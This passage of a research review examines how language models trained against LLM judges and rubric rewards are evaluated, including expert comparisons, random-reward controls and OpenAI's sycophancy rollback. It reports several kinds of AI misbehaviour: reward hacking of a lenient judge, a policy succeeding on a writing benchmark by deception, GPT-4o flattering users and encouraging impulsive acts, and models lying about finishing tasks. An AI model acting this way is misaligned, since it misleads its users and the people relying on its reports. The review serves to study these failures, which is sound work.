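Only some medical questions can be graded against a hidden answer key. VeriFree, which uses no judge, brought a small gain on multiple-choice health questions, but these test knowledge rather than the ability to give advice, for example to a parent whose child has a fever. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), GPT-5 scored 46.2% on HealthBench Hard, well above the leading models at the time of the benchmark's release. This is OpenAI's own figure, and the announcement doesn't describe the rewards used to train GPT-5 on health.

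### Research plans in front of researchers

The most informative check outside mathematics concerns plans for research projects. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, describe how a team at Meta and several universities trained a policy to write them without carrying out any experiments:

1. Llama-4-Maverick read published papers and extracted from each a research goal, a rubric and a reference plan. Claude 4 Sonnet picked the best example from each paper and cut the rubric to ten criteria.
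2. The policy, Qwen3-30B, saw only the goal and wrote a plan of at most 750 words.
3. A frozen copy of the untrained policy acted as judge, with access to the rubric and the reference plan. It first listed the plan's weaknesses, because the judge had otherwise been too lenient.
4. For each criterion, the judge checked the relevant part of the plan against seven general guidelines, such as "no overlooked flaws". A criterion counted as met only if the judge found no violation.
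5. The reward was the share of criteria met, minus a penalty if the plan was too long.

The machine-learning policy's training data came from 6,872 conference papers. Twenty-five people with machine-learning experience, from graduate students to senior practitioners, compared the trained policy's plans with the original model's for 100 goals. Three of them compared the plans for each goal, with each comparison taking 45 minutes, for a total of 225 hours.

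| Question | Comparisons won by the trained policy |
|---|---|
| Which plan better meets the goal's requirements? | 77.1% |
| Which would lead to better research outcomes? | 73.4% |
| Which investigates more soundly? | 72.5% |
| Which is more useful overall? | 70.0% |
| Which is clearer to carry out? | 43.7% |
| Which is more feasible, with less needless complexity? | 36.4% |

The overall preference is well beyond chance, but the improvement was modest, with the average score rising from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10. All three experts agreed on 33 goals, and on 31 of them they preferred the trained policy's plan. If each expert had independently had a 70% chance of preferring the trained plan, about 34 goals would have gone unanimously to the trained policy and 3 to the original. The unanimous cases therefore add little evidence beyond the overall 70% preference.

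The two questions that the trained policy lost reveal a flaw in the judge. During training, the judge's scores for cost and effort efficiency kept rising, while those from Claude 4 Sonnet, which Goel and colleagues used as a stronger grader, fell. The experts' assessment of feasibility agreed with Claude's. The judge's total score also kept rising after about step 120, when Claude's began to diverge from it, so the researchers used the policy from step 100. This supports tracking a reference score from a stronger model during training.

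On individual goals, however, models predicted the experts' preferences poorly. Agreement between the majority vote of three frontier models and the experts' consensus was only 0.297, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Goel and colleagues argue that such noisy grading is still useful when averaged over many goals.

Nobody carried out the study's plans, so the preference for "better research outcomes" is a prediction. The main account of the study doesn't mention blinding, and the trained policy's plans were visibly more complex. Qwen3 may have been trained on the papers that the test goals came from, although this would help both models. Only the three frontier models graded the plans for medical research and for new papers in physics, economics and other fields, and their grades showed relative gains of 12–22% across fields. The policy trained on medical papers also scored 15%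 higher than the original model on machine-learning goals, so it probably learned, in part, how any good plan should look.

### Reports, fiction and legal work

The nearest evidence for long research reports comes from *Rubric Dropout*, where the quality of answers to research questions, as graded by Claude Sonnet 4.6, fell later in training. Experts do not seem to have reviewed any policy trained to write such reports. Using a different judge would not settle whether the gains hold up, because Rao and Callison-Burch found that judges often disagree about a report's critical analysis.

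Gains in creative writing are no better checked. The QUBRIC model's gain was measured on the same kind of benchmark on which the Meta and Yale policy succeeded by deception. QUBRIC's gain may still be real, but only readers could settle whether it is. OpenAI calls GPT-5 its most capable writing collaborator and prints its samples beside GPT-4o's, but doesn't report a blind comparison by readers.

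In law, VeriFree's gain was on multiple-choice questions with hidden answers, while QUBRIC's larger gain was on legal writing that a model graded. No lawyer appears to have compared the QUBRIC model's writing with the original model's.

For other professional work, OpenAI has reported two results based on expert evaluations, but neither isolates the effect of a judge. Patwardhan and colleagues prompted GPT-5 to inspect its documents for errors and used another instance of GPT-5 to choose the best of four attempts. The experts' preference for GPT-5's work rose by 5 points, which the researchers credit to the prompt, but they don't report the effect of the selection separately. OpenAI also reports that outside experts preferred GPT-5 pro, which uses more computation per answer, to the standard reasoning version on 67.8% of more than 1,000 work-related prompts. GPT-5 pro runs computations in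 parallel, but OpenAI doesn't disclose whether a judge chooses among the results.

OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) reports that further training improved an experimental version of GPT-5 on GDPval. The post doesn't specify the reward used in training, the size of the gain, or who or what graded the results.

A model can do well in blind comparisons and still have rare, serious failures. When GPT-5's work lost to a professional's, other experts rated how bad the failure was. They classed about 3% of the failures as catastrophic, a category that includes a wrong diagnosis or advice that causes physical harm. In 23% of the ratings, they thought GPT-5's work was actually better. The first comparisons were also not perfectly blind, because the experts could sometimes guess which model they were reading. OpenAI's models used many dashes, and Grok occasionally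 named itself.

### Whether a meaningless reward would have worked as well

Even if experts prefer a trained policy to the original model, the judge's scores may not be the cause, because some models improve when the rewards carry no information. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned at random. Its score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when a program rewarded correct answers.

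Shao and colleagues trace this to a detail of the training algorithm, GRPO, which compares each answer with the others in its group. GRPO keeps updates small by ignoring further pushes on a token once its probability has changed by a set fraction. This can favor habits the model already has, as a simplified example with a 20% limit shows. A token with a probability of 0.9 can never reach its upper limit of 1.08, but penalties are cut off at its lower limit of 0.72. A token with a probability of 0.1 can reach both its limits, 0.12 and 0.08. Random rewards push up and down equally often, but only the downward pushes on the likely token ever meet a limit, so it tends to become even more likely.

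In Qwen2.5-Math, one such habit was to reason by writing code without running it, which was correlated with correct answers. Random and other uninformative rewards raised the share of answers containing such code from 65% to over 90%. These kinds of rewards often did not improve Llama 3 or OLMo-2, so Shao and colleagues recommend testing any training method on several model families.

Other researchers suspect that the gains come from memorization. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested random rewards, rewards for wrong answers, and rewards for matching the model's most common wrong answer. It traces the gains to test problems that Qwen had already seen, and reports that only correct rewards gave steady improvement on fresh problems. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports this view and identifies layers where the model seems to switch from reasoning to recall. But Chen and colleagues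 (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, propose how uninformative rewards could also help when the model hasn't seen the test problems.

For a policy trained against a judge, the matching control would be to shuffle the judge's scores among the 16 replies to each question. The scores would then be unrelated to the replies, so any remaining gain would not come from the judge's assessments. No study of rubric training seems to have done this, and most such studies use Qwen models. HealthBench has no single answer to memorize, but training could still strengthen a habit that graders like, such as writing long, well-organized replies.

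Some experiments partly control for the effect of reinforcement learning itself. Gunjal and colleagues' policy scored 10.9 points higher on HealthBench when its judge had the physicians' rubric than when the judge had no rubric. Both runs used the same policy and algorithm, so reinforcement learning alone can't explain the difference. Goel and colleagues repeated their training on models from other families. With Claude as the grader, the share of criteria met rose from 4.9% to 18.5% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 12.0% to 16.7% for Gemma-3-4B. The Llama gain is reassuring because random rewards often fail on Llama models. But the human experts compared only the trained Qwen policy with the original Qwen, so their 70% preference has no such control.

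### An update that users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI gave its account of the cause in a second post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), but no outside investigation has confirmed it.

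OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals with different weights. One update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The new signal probably increased flattery because users sometimes prefer replies that agree with them. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations could increase flattery in some cases.

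OpenAI's automated tests looked good before the release, and people in a small user trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers reported that its behavior "felt" slightly off, but none of the release tests measured flattery. OpenAI went ahead because of the users' response, which it later called the wrong decision. It finished the release on a Friday, saw the problem by Sunday and began restoring the old version on Monday.

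The faulty reward came from users rather than a language-model judge, but it failed in the way that sceptics of such judges describe. The training score favoured agreeable replies, and the user trial that should have caught this bias also largely measured whether people liked the replies. Use by real people is therefore an independent check only if it measures more than approval. A parent, for example, may like a reassuring reply about a fever that needs urgent care.

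OpenAI promised to let concerns about a model's behavior block a release even when user trials look good, and to add tests for flattery. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5 cut flattering replies from 14.5% to under 6% on prompts designed to provoke them. The company noted that reducing flattery can also reduce users' satisfaction.

### What laboratories say about graders in training

Large developers now describe learned graders as a normal part of training for open-ended work. DeepSeek used a reward model in the last stage of R1's training, and Amodei has included rewards based on human preferences among those that scale. In its account of the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the responses among the qualities it tries to capture with its rewards, and says that each signal "has its quirks".

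The GPT-5 announcement warns that reasoning models may learn to lie about having finished a task to earn a high reward. When OpenAI removed the images from questions about charts, its earlier model o3 still gave confident answers 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. A footnote adds that GPT-4o, the standard grader for the MultiChallenge benchmark, often scored replies wrongly, and that a reasoning model graded the samples OpenAI inspected much more accurately. In September 2025, OpenAI publicly released its automated GDPval grader but said it was not reliable enough to replace experts.

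OpenAI's fullest statement on training came in 2026 from Yann Dubois, who co-leads a team that does the final stages of training there. In The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*, an edited transcript of a podcast interview, he said that the company had trained its early reasoning models mainly on tasks with verifiable rewards and had since applied the same algorithms to "the messy real world". He called language-model judges "absolutely critical" for both training and evaluation, because each better model can help to teach the next. He saw no reason other fields could not follow mathematics and code, but acknowledged that verifiable fields were easier and that developers knew less about law and medicine. Dubois gave no measurements of how well the judges work.

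He also gave two reasons why outside checks are becoming harder to obtain. Models now outperform most people in some fields, so fewer people can grade them. And almost any evaluation method can also serve as a reward, so developers train on similar data and the evaluation soon loses its value. Goel and colleagues relied on Claude to decide when to stop training, but they point out that a developer with the strongest model would need human experts for that as well.
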